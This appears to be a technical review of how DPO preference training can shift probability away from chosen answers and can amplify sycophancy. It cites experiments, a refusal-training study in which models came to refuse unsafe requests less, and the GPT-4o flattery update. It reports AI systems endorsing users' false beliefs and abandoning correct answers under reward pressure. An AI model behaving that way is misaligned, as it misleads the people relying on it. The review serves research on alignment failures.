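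This can be harmless. A log-probability of −20 is about two chances in a billion, so the model would almost never have produced that exact string anyway. The effect depends on which other answers become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they say the same thing in other words. They call it catastrophic if those answers are much worse, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

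Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give a condition for a single training step to lower the chosen answer. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g⁻ that of the rejected answer's. A DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes roughly in proportion to

g⁺ · (g⁺ − g⁻) = ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

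The first term is the gain from training the model towards the chosen answer. The second is the side effect of training it away from the rejected answer, and it is large when the two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways. The chosen answer becomes less likely if the side effect exceeds the gain, which can happen only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺.

The probability of the chosen answer often rises at first and falls later. Jian and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5 0.5B, and *ACPO* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that process images and text. Once the fall begins, it tends to continue. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent lost more in every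 later epoch.

### Token unembeddings: how "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues explain where the probability goes by looking at the last step of the model's computation. Every token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z, called its unembedding, which does not depend on the prompt. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of W_z with the current hidden embedding h, then converts the scores into probabilities.

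If both answers are single tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities is (W⁺ − W⁻) · h. Moving h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻ increases this difference fastest, but it also changes the score of every other token z in proportion to W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻). Tokens whose unembeddings point in that direction gain the most, whether or not they are similar in meaning to the chosen token.

In an example with invented numbers, the chosen token "No" has the unembedding (2, 0) and the rejected token "Never" has (3, 1). The first coordinate represents negation and the second emphasis. Training therefore moves h by (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1).

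| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | −2 | 90% | 44.9% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 1) | −4 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 2% | 54.5% |

The update increased how likely "No" is relative to "Never" from 11 times to 83 times, as the loss is designed to do. But "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from it also meant moving away from negation, and "Yes" became the most likely answer. In real training the unembeddings change too, which raises the probability of "No" again, so the chosen token does not always become less likely.

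Razin and colleagues found this effect in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, trained each model for one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
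|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

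The size of the drop in the chosen token's probability is a poor measure of the harm. When the chosen and rejected tokens were opposites, the lost probability went mainly to harmless variants of the chosen token, even if the drop was very large, but when they were near-synonyms, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

Other researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the SFT stage before DPO. None of these is necessary, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement in an 8-billion-parameter model with one training example, and also in base models without SFT. These factors may still make it worse.

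### The CHES score

With longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the unembeddings. If two answers produce similar embeddings, pushing one down tends to pull the other down with it. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each answer, they add up the final-layer embeddings from which the model predicts the answer's tokens. Writing H⁺ for the chosen answer's sum and H⁻ for the rejected answer's,

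CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This score has the same form as the condition from Jian and colleagues but the opposite sign, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less likely.

Suppose H⁺ = (3, 1), so ‖H⁺‖² = 10. If H⁻ = (4, 2), the dot product is 14 and the score is 14 − 10 = +4. If H⁻ = (1, 3), the dot product is 6 and the score is 6 − 10 = −4. The first pair carries the higher risk because its rejected answer extends further along the chosen answer's direction than the chosen answer itself does.

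The score also depends on length, because a longer answer has more embeddings in its sum. To correct for this, Razin and colleagues also use a version that replaces each sum with an average. If the chosen answer above has two tokens and the first rejected answer has four, the averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), and the score changes from +4 to −0.75.

The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can change separately, and it sets a series of coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models tested. Because of these simplifications, the score needed an experimental check. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO separately on each group. In every model, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely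 in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the answers and the similarity of their last embeddings, did not predict the losses.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues found the most serious case when they trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and if only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the chosen one.

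After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. No pair had rewarded compliance over refusal. The cause is similar to that in the "No" and "Never" case. Most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and probability moved away from refusals altogether.

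Razin and colleagues then compared ways to prevent this. One was to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y⁺|x)

In the worked example at the start of this section, the chosen log-probability fell by 5 while the DPO loss fell by 0.473. With λ = 0.1, the new term would rise by 0.5, so the total loss would rise by 0.027 and training would not reward that change.

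The other method was to filter the data, keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Both methods prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

This task may not have needed CHES. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, so the filter mostly favoured pairs with one of each. A developer could select those pairs using the refusal labels alone. CHES would be more useful for data without such labels, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering by it improves general instruction-following.

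In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, an early fix broadly similar to the SFT term. It adds a penalty to the DPO loss to counter the fall in the chosen answer's probability, and developers have to choose the penalty's weight. They also showed in controlled settings that pairs with only small differences in wording could cause displacement. The later CHES experiments support their view that similarity is the problem, but not their way of measuring similarity.

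### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, which they call the squeezing effect. It occurs when training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely. Lowering one token's probability raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most.

Suppose a model is choosing between four tokens and training pushes down only D.

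| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +0.80 | 89.0% |
| B | 15% | +0.15 | 8.7% |
| C | 4% | +0.04 | 2.1% |
| D (pushed down) | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The rejected token, D, loses less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains nine, mostly from B and C. If B is the chosen token, pushing down D has nearly halved B's probability.

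However, DPO also pushes B up, which on its own would change the four scores by −0.80, +0.85, −0.04 and −0.01. Adding the two sets of changes gives 0, +1, 0 and −1, so A and C keep their old scores and B's probability rises to about 33 per cent. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the chosen answer never loses probability when answers are a single token long and the hidden embedding stays fixed. Squeezing alone therefore cannot explain displacement. A full explanation must also include changes in the embeddings.

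With longer answers, the upward and downward pushes act on different parts of the text and may not cancel. Ren and Sutherland found signs of squeezing when they trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback. Over eight epochs of DPO, every type of answer they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the chosen answer. To see where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, which means the model assigned much more probability to its top predictions. These tokens do not form a real answer, so the increase doesn't show whether the model's claims became more or less accurate.

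As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be so unlikely. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model beat the ordinary SFT model in only 47 per cent of comparisons before DPO, but in 69 per cent after both models had four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent.

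Later work adds to this account. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that chosen answers become less likely late in training because DPO has by then made the rejected answers very unlikely, which strengthens the squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones, because DPO's weighting does not shrink their gradients enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. It treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but the proof by Razin and colleagues is a good reason to distinguish the two.

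### The 3D-properties and the source of the answers

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of the same decline. The rejected answer's likelihood drops sharply, training degrades into only suppressing rejected answers, and probability spreads to answers outside the dataset.

Yan and colleagues start from the gradients of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The gradient for the rejected answer is larger than that for the chosen one by a factor of π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x). If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 400, and it keeps growing as the rejected answer's probability falls. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that the rejected term can come to dominate the loss. But the two gradients are always equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, so the factor of 400 can't by itself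 explain why the chosen answer becomes less likely. To explain that, Yan and colleagues rely on the two answers sharing tokens and patterns, which makes their account similar to that of Razin and colleagues.

Yan and colleagues' toy model, a small network choosing among ten possible responses, went through all three stages. The decline was milder when the model already gave the chosen and rejected responses a fairly high probability, as it would if it had written them itself. The team then tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. The table shows the percentage of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

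| Training pairs | Baichuan2 13B | Baichuan2 33B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Both answers from the model itself | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Chosen from outside, rejected from the model | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Chosen from the model, rejected from outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Both answers from outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Pairs written by the model itself worked best at both sizes. Outside answers lowered the 13B model's score by 5.4 points but raised the 33B model's by 2.1, so their harm is less consistent. The chosen outside answers were reference solutions and the rejected ones were a weaker model's attempts, so their quality and style changed along with their source.

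Training on answers the model wrote itself doesn't always prevent this problem either. In the refusal experiment, each model had written both answers in every pair, and its refusal rate still collapsed. The squeezing effect should have been mild there, because the rejected answers were ones the model was fairly likely to give, so the similarity of the two answers is a better explanation.

Yan and colleagues also tried separate betas for chosen and rejected answers, lowering the one for rejected answers to slow the fall in their likelihood. This improved on standard DPO in mathematics, but in a poetry task scores stopped improving once that beta fell below about 0.08.

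### Whether the fall is inevitable

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), an earlier analysis concluded that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen answer's likelihood. The argument is that the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from the reference model, where π is the model being trained and π₀ is the reference, is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. If the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes, their average log-probability must fall as the trained model moves away from the reference.

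That condition roughly holds if a developer first runs SFT on the chosen answers. It also fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that a longer SFT stage makes the later fall in their likelihood worse. But if the reference model wrote both answers in each pair, the argument applies only to the chosen and rejected answers taken together, and the chosen answers can become more likely if the rejected ones fall further in likelihood. The low-CHES groups show that chosen answers sometimes become more likely, so "inevitably" is too strong.

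Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss fits two problems equally well. In the problem from which Rafailov and colleagues derived it, a penalty keeps the model close to the reference on all possible answers, while in the other, the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under the second problem, the best model gives each dataset answer at most 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its original probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The loss therefore permits displacement, but the theorem doesn't establish which solution training will reach.

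SquaredPO, a proposed modification of the DPO loss, divides beta by the ratio π/π₀ separately for each answer. If an answer becomes 148 times less likely than under the reference model, its effective beta becomes 148 times larger, which tends to push its probability back towards the reference value. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to the starting model's.

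| Epochs of training | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO reduced the fall in the chosen answers' likelihood but did not remove it. After one epoch (first row), DPO had already made many chosen summaries less likely, yet its win rate was slightly higher than SquaredPO's, so the early displacement was probably harmless. Many developers train for only one to three epochs, which may be why displacement often goes unnoticed.

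Other recent fixes also change the balance between the chosen and rejected answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) scales the rejected answer's reward, and *ACPO* restrains the two answers unequally to keep the chosen one steady. Jian and colleagues combine DPO with continued SFT.

Researchers have not settled how much a single pair can contribute to displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on an isolated pair made the chosen answer more likely, as intended, along with answers that had similar meanings. The paper suggests that such spillover between examples may cause displacement in larger datasets. Razin and colleagues saw the chosen answer's probability fall sharply when training on a single prompt, but this was over a whole training run and with very short answers, so the two results are compatible. As of September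 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still cites similarity between the chosen and rejected answers as a cause of displacement.

### What displacement could do to honesty

The refusal experiment does not show a loss of honesty. A model that starts giving dangerous instructions has become less safe, but the instructions may be accurate, and the model may represent them as true. The tests with "No" and "Never" come a little closer to showing a loss of honesty, because the model reversed its stated opinion without any training signal favouring the new one. But those prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and Razin and colleagues did not check whether its underlying view had changed.

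The closest evidence about false answers comes from mathematics. Most problems have only one correct result, so almost all the probability that correct solutions lose goes to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues suggest that the losses other researchers have seen on mathematics and reasoning tests after DPO may be cases of catastrophic displacement. Jian and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 0.5B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 44.3 per cent after SFT to 35.4 per cent after DPO. Llama 3.2 1B lost only 0.9 points. A lower score does not prove that displacement occurred, because overfitting or a change in the style of reasoning could also cause it.

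Jian and colleagues also tracked answer probabilities for a single question, "11 × 12 = ?". They used five of the model's correct answers as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, and left its most likely answer out of the training data. DPO raised the probabilities of the chosen answers and the omitted answer, and lowered those of the rejected ones. This does not directly show DPO making chosen answers less likely and a wrong answer more likely, because the chosen answers became more likely and Jian and colleagues do not say whether the omitted answer was wrong.

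*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) shows a related problem in models that describe images. After preference training on answers from other sources, tokens for things not in the image could remain the model's most likely choices. In such cases, training fails to remove an existing error rather than shifting the model from a true answer to a false one.

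None of these studies directly shows displacement moving probability from a true chosen answer to a false one. To test for this shift, a researcher could train on pairs of correct answers to factual questions, then track the total probability of all correct answers and of all false ones. Tracking only the chosen string would not be enough, since "Canberra" might lose probability to another correct answer, such as "It's Canberra".

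Even that test would measure truthfulness rather than honesty, unless the researcher also checked whether the model still represented the original answer as true.

Admissions of ignorance may be especially vulnerable to this effect. Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer "I'm not certain" to "I don't know" so that it expresses uncertainty more gracefully. This pair resembles the pairs of refusals that made Llama comply with unsafe requests. Training on it could likewise move probability from both admissions to a confident guess. None of the experiments above tested such pairs.

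## How preference labels can reward agreement over truth

DPO could also make a model less honest even without side effects such as likelihood displacement. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong, DPO will teach the model to agree.

In this section, agreement means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. It includes sycophantic agreement and cases in which the user states the false belief at the start.

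### What raters and preference models choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the main early evidence. The study tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In another test, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though the test used only poems they could attribute correctly when asked, so this looks more like dishonesty than ignorance.

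Developers had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the HH dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the rater's choice for 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (or reward model) trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

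Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the endorsements, because the team had picked each one from 4,096 candidates for its high score under a similar preference model, while the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsements, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These raters did not hold the false beliefs themselves and could not look up the facts, so when they chose an endorsement, they may have been persuaded by it rather than pleased to be agreed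 with.

Using the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. But during reinforcement learning against the same preference model, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to their tastes. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

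### How strong the preference is

A dataset can favour agreement simply because the user is right, which is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong in three datasets of human choices. The table shows how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

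| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, gives more cause for concern. Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries, showed almost no preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, but they point out that a model could learn to associate agreement with reward in general, even from data in which most of the agreement is justified.

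Raters may also reward tact without rewarding falsehood. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily reduce the reward for agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, and that AI judges favoured them more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on 20 such values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent when the rubric emphasised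 the value and 36.9 per cent when it emphasised the opposite. The team had selected these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much a given preference for agreement should change a model. Let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal model multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a weight w = exp(r/β) and divides by Z, the average weight. (Shapira and colleagues define beta as the inverse of DPO's beta, so the formulas here are converted.)

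Writing E₀ for an average over the starting model's answers, the rate of agreement after training is E₀[A·w]/Z. Subtracting the original rate, E₀[A], and using Z = E₀[w] gives

change in agreement = ( E₀[A·w] − E₀[A]·E₀[w] ) / Z = Cov₀(A, w) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights than correcting ones. This formula is exact. If differences in reward are small compared with beta, w is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1, taking the average reward as zero. To first order, then,

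change in agreement ≈ Cov₀(A, r) / β

Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, r₁ their mean reward and r₀ the mean reward of the correcting answers. Then E₀[A·r] = p·r₁ and E₀[r] = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, so the covariance simplifies to

Cov₀(A, r) = p·r₁ − p·( p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ ) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average, and falls if they earn less.

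Suppose that 30 per cent of answers agree with a false belief, that each receives 0.5 more reward than a correction, and that β = 1. The first-order estimate of the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, which would raise agreement to 40.5 per cent. Multiplying the agreeing share by e^0.5 (about 1.65) and rescaling gives the exact figure, 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.7) = 41.4 per cent.

Smaller betas give much larger changes.

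| Beta | Agreement after training, exact | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 135% (impossible) |

At DPO's common setting of β = 0.1, the approximation fails and the ideal model agrees almost every time, even though a reward gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer only 62 per cent of the time. Even a preference of 56 per cent, in line with the largest single-feature effect in the study by Sharma and colleagues, would raise agreement from 30 to about 83 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because real training rarely gets close to the ideal solution, but they do show that a slight preference in the labels can greatly increase how often the model agrees.

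The starting model's confidence also matters, because p(1 − p) is small when the model almost never agrees. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 1, an agreement rate of 1 per cent would rise only to 1.6 per cent. Confidence protects less under strong optimisation. At β = 0.1, the same model's rate would rise to 60 per cent.

Stronger optimisation can turn an increase in agreement into a decrease. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while 95 per cent of corrections earn 0 and the other 5 per cent are excellent and earn 3. Agreeing answers have the higher mean reward, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 30 to 37 per cent. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, the exponential gives the few excellent corrections so much weight that agreement falls from 30 to 13 per cent.

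### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from the labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their rewards. If raters' choices fit this model, the gap, r₁ − r₀, is the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Pairs in which both answers agree with the user, or both correct the user, provide no direct evidence about this gap.

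This average can favour correction even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60 per cent of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairings and 1 per cent of the time in the rest. They win 54 per cent overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. The reward therefore slightly favours correction, because the few agreeing answers that raters almost always reject outweigh the many that they mildly prefer.

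Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, labels should be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture. But the three datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

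### Why the result covers DPO, and where it stops

The covariance formula depends only on the final model, and Rafailov and colleagues showed that PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution. DPO's implicit reward may differ from the raters' reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, but this difference multiplies w and Z by the same factor, which cancels. An ideal DPO model therefore agrees with false beliefs exactly as often as an ideal PPO model trained on the same preferences with the same beta.

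This equivalence requires raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the ideal solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen without that flexibility. Its example has three possible answers and a model with one adjustable number, θ. This report adds the labels below to connect the example to agreement.

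| Answer | Raters' reward | Probability is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 1 | e^θ |
| Corrects the user | 2 | e^−θ |
| Makes no sense | 0 | 1 |

Training starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. Raters like the correction best, but suppose nearly all the pairs compare the agreeing answer with the nonsensical one. DPO fits those pairs by raising θ, which also makes the correction less likely. With β = 1, θ settles near 1, the probability of the agreeing answer doubles to about 67 per cent, and that of the correction falls to 9 per cent. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead, because that increases the reward. A large language model is far more flexible than this example, but it still cannot adjust every answer's probability independently.

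According to Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the raters' preferences but the chat model cannot represent the ideal solution. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. They also construct a task in which only a few of many features affect the reward, and RLHF can learn the reward from far fewer comparisons than DPO. But they measure success by the raters' reward, so if raters reward agreement with false beliefs, a method that recovers their preferences more accurately may produce a less truthful model.

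Real training can also stop early or cause likelihood displacement, and the ideal solution accounts for neither. Training on pairs in which both responses correct the user might make a model less willing to correct users, just as training on pairs of refusals made models refuse less often in an experiment by Razin and colleagues.

### How well the prediction holds up

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, with a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to agree and 64 under an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the rate was similar across three reward models of 0.4 to 7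 billion parameters. Style may explain some of the difference in scores, because the instruction to agree could also have made the answers more confident or encouraging.

Shapira and colleagues next split the prompts by whether a reward model scored agreeing answers higher than other answers, and had a different model, trained only with SFT, write several answers to each. As the reward model chose the best from more answers, agreement rose on the prompts where it scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the theory but is not a demanding test, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. A PPO model trained from the same SFT checkpoint also agreed with users more often than that checkpoint did. Shapira and colleagues did not run DPO or trace any reward model's bias back to its human labels.

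They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · log( m₁ / m₀ )

Here m₁ and m₀ are the starting model's average weights w for agreeing and correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest in KL divergence to the ideal uncorrected model, among all models that agree no more than the starting model.

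The correction does not remove agreement present before training. It also requires a developer to know which prompts contain false beliefs and to detect agreement reliably, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test it, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Standard DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract the penalty, but by the same algebra a developer could add λ(A⁺ − A⁻) to the reward difference inside the DPO loss, where A⁺ and A⁻ record whether the chosen and rejected answers each agree with the user. The added term would account for the part of the rater's choice that is due to agreement.

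### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

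OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training signal in more detail. OpenAI usually applied SFT, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

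This fits the idea that a reward gap can change a model's behaviour, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the new signal. OpenAI also did not mention DPO in its account, so the episode is not evidence of a fault in DPO's loss. It does show how ordinary checks can miss sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and trials based on user preference can share the bias of the ratings used in training.

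### How much DPO adds in open models

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Two of them, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, were trained with DPO. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after DPO.

| Test | OLMo 3, SFT | OLMo 3, DPO | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 60.5 | 63.8 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
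| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 79.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user in personal matters | 83.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

DPO raised sycophancy in four of these six comparisons, by 1.7 points on average across all six. Only the first test has objectively correct answers, and on it one model became worse and the other better. Both models gave up correct answers even more often before SFT, at 78.4 and 59.0 per cent, so the behaviour cannot have originated with DPO. The largest later increase came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points.

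Despite these results, preference labels may still contribute to sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones along an internal direction associated with sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also note that stronger chat models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data. Some of the sycophancy that appears during SFT may therefore have started with an earlier model's raters. Sycophancy may also spread without biased labels, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO can pass it on through pairs whose chosen answers agree with users no more often than the rejected ones.

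## How sycophancy passes from teacher models through neutral-looking pairs

DPO can make a model more sycophantic even when the preference labels do not favour agreement. The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, an August 2026 paper by Camila Blank and colleagues, who studied how a student model picks up habits from the teacher models that write its training answers. A student usually became more likely to abandon correct answers if the teacher that wrote the chosen answers did so more often than the teacher that wrote the rejected ones. This happened even though the training pairs contained almost no conversations in which a user disputed an answer.

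### Delta learning

Most preference data requires a person or a judge model to decide which answer is better. Delta learning, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, skips that step. A stronger model writes every chosen answer and a weaker model writes every rejected one. The student learns from the difference between the two, so the chosen answers don't have to be better than the student's own.

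Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on a stylistic feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in several ways and counted the headings in each copy's replies to new prompts.

| Training | Average number of bold headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
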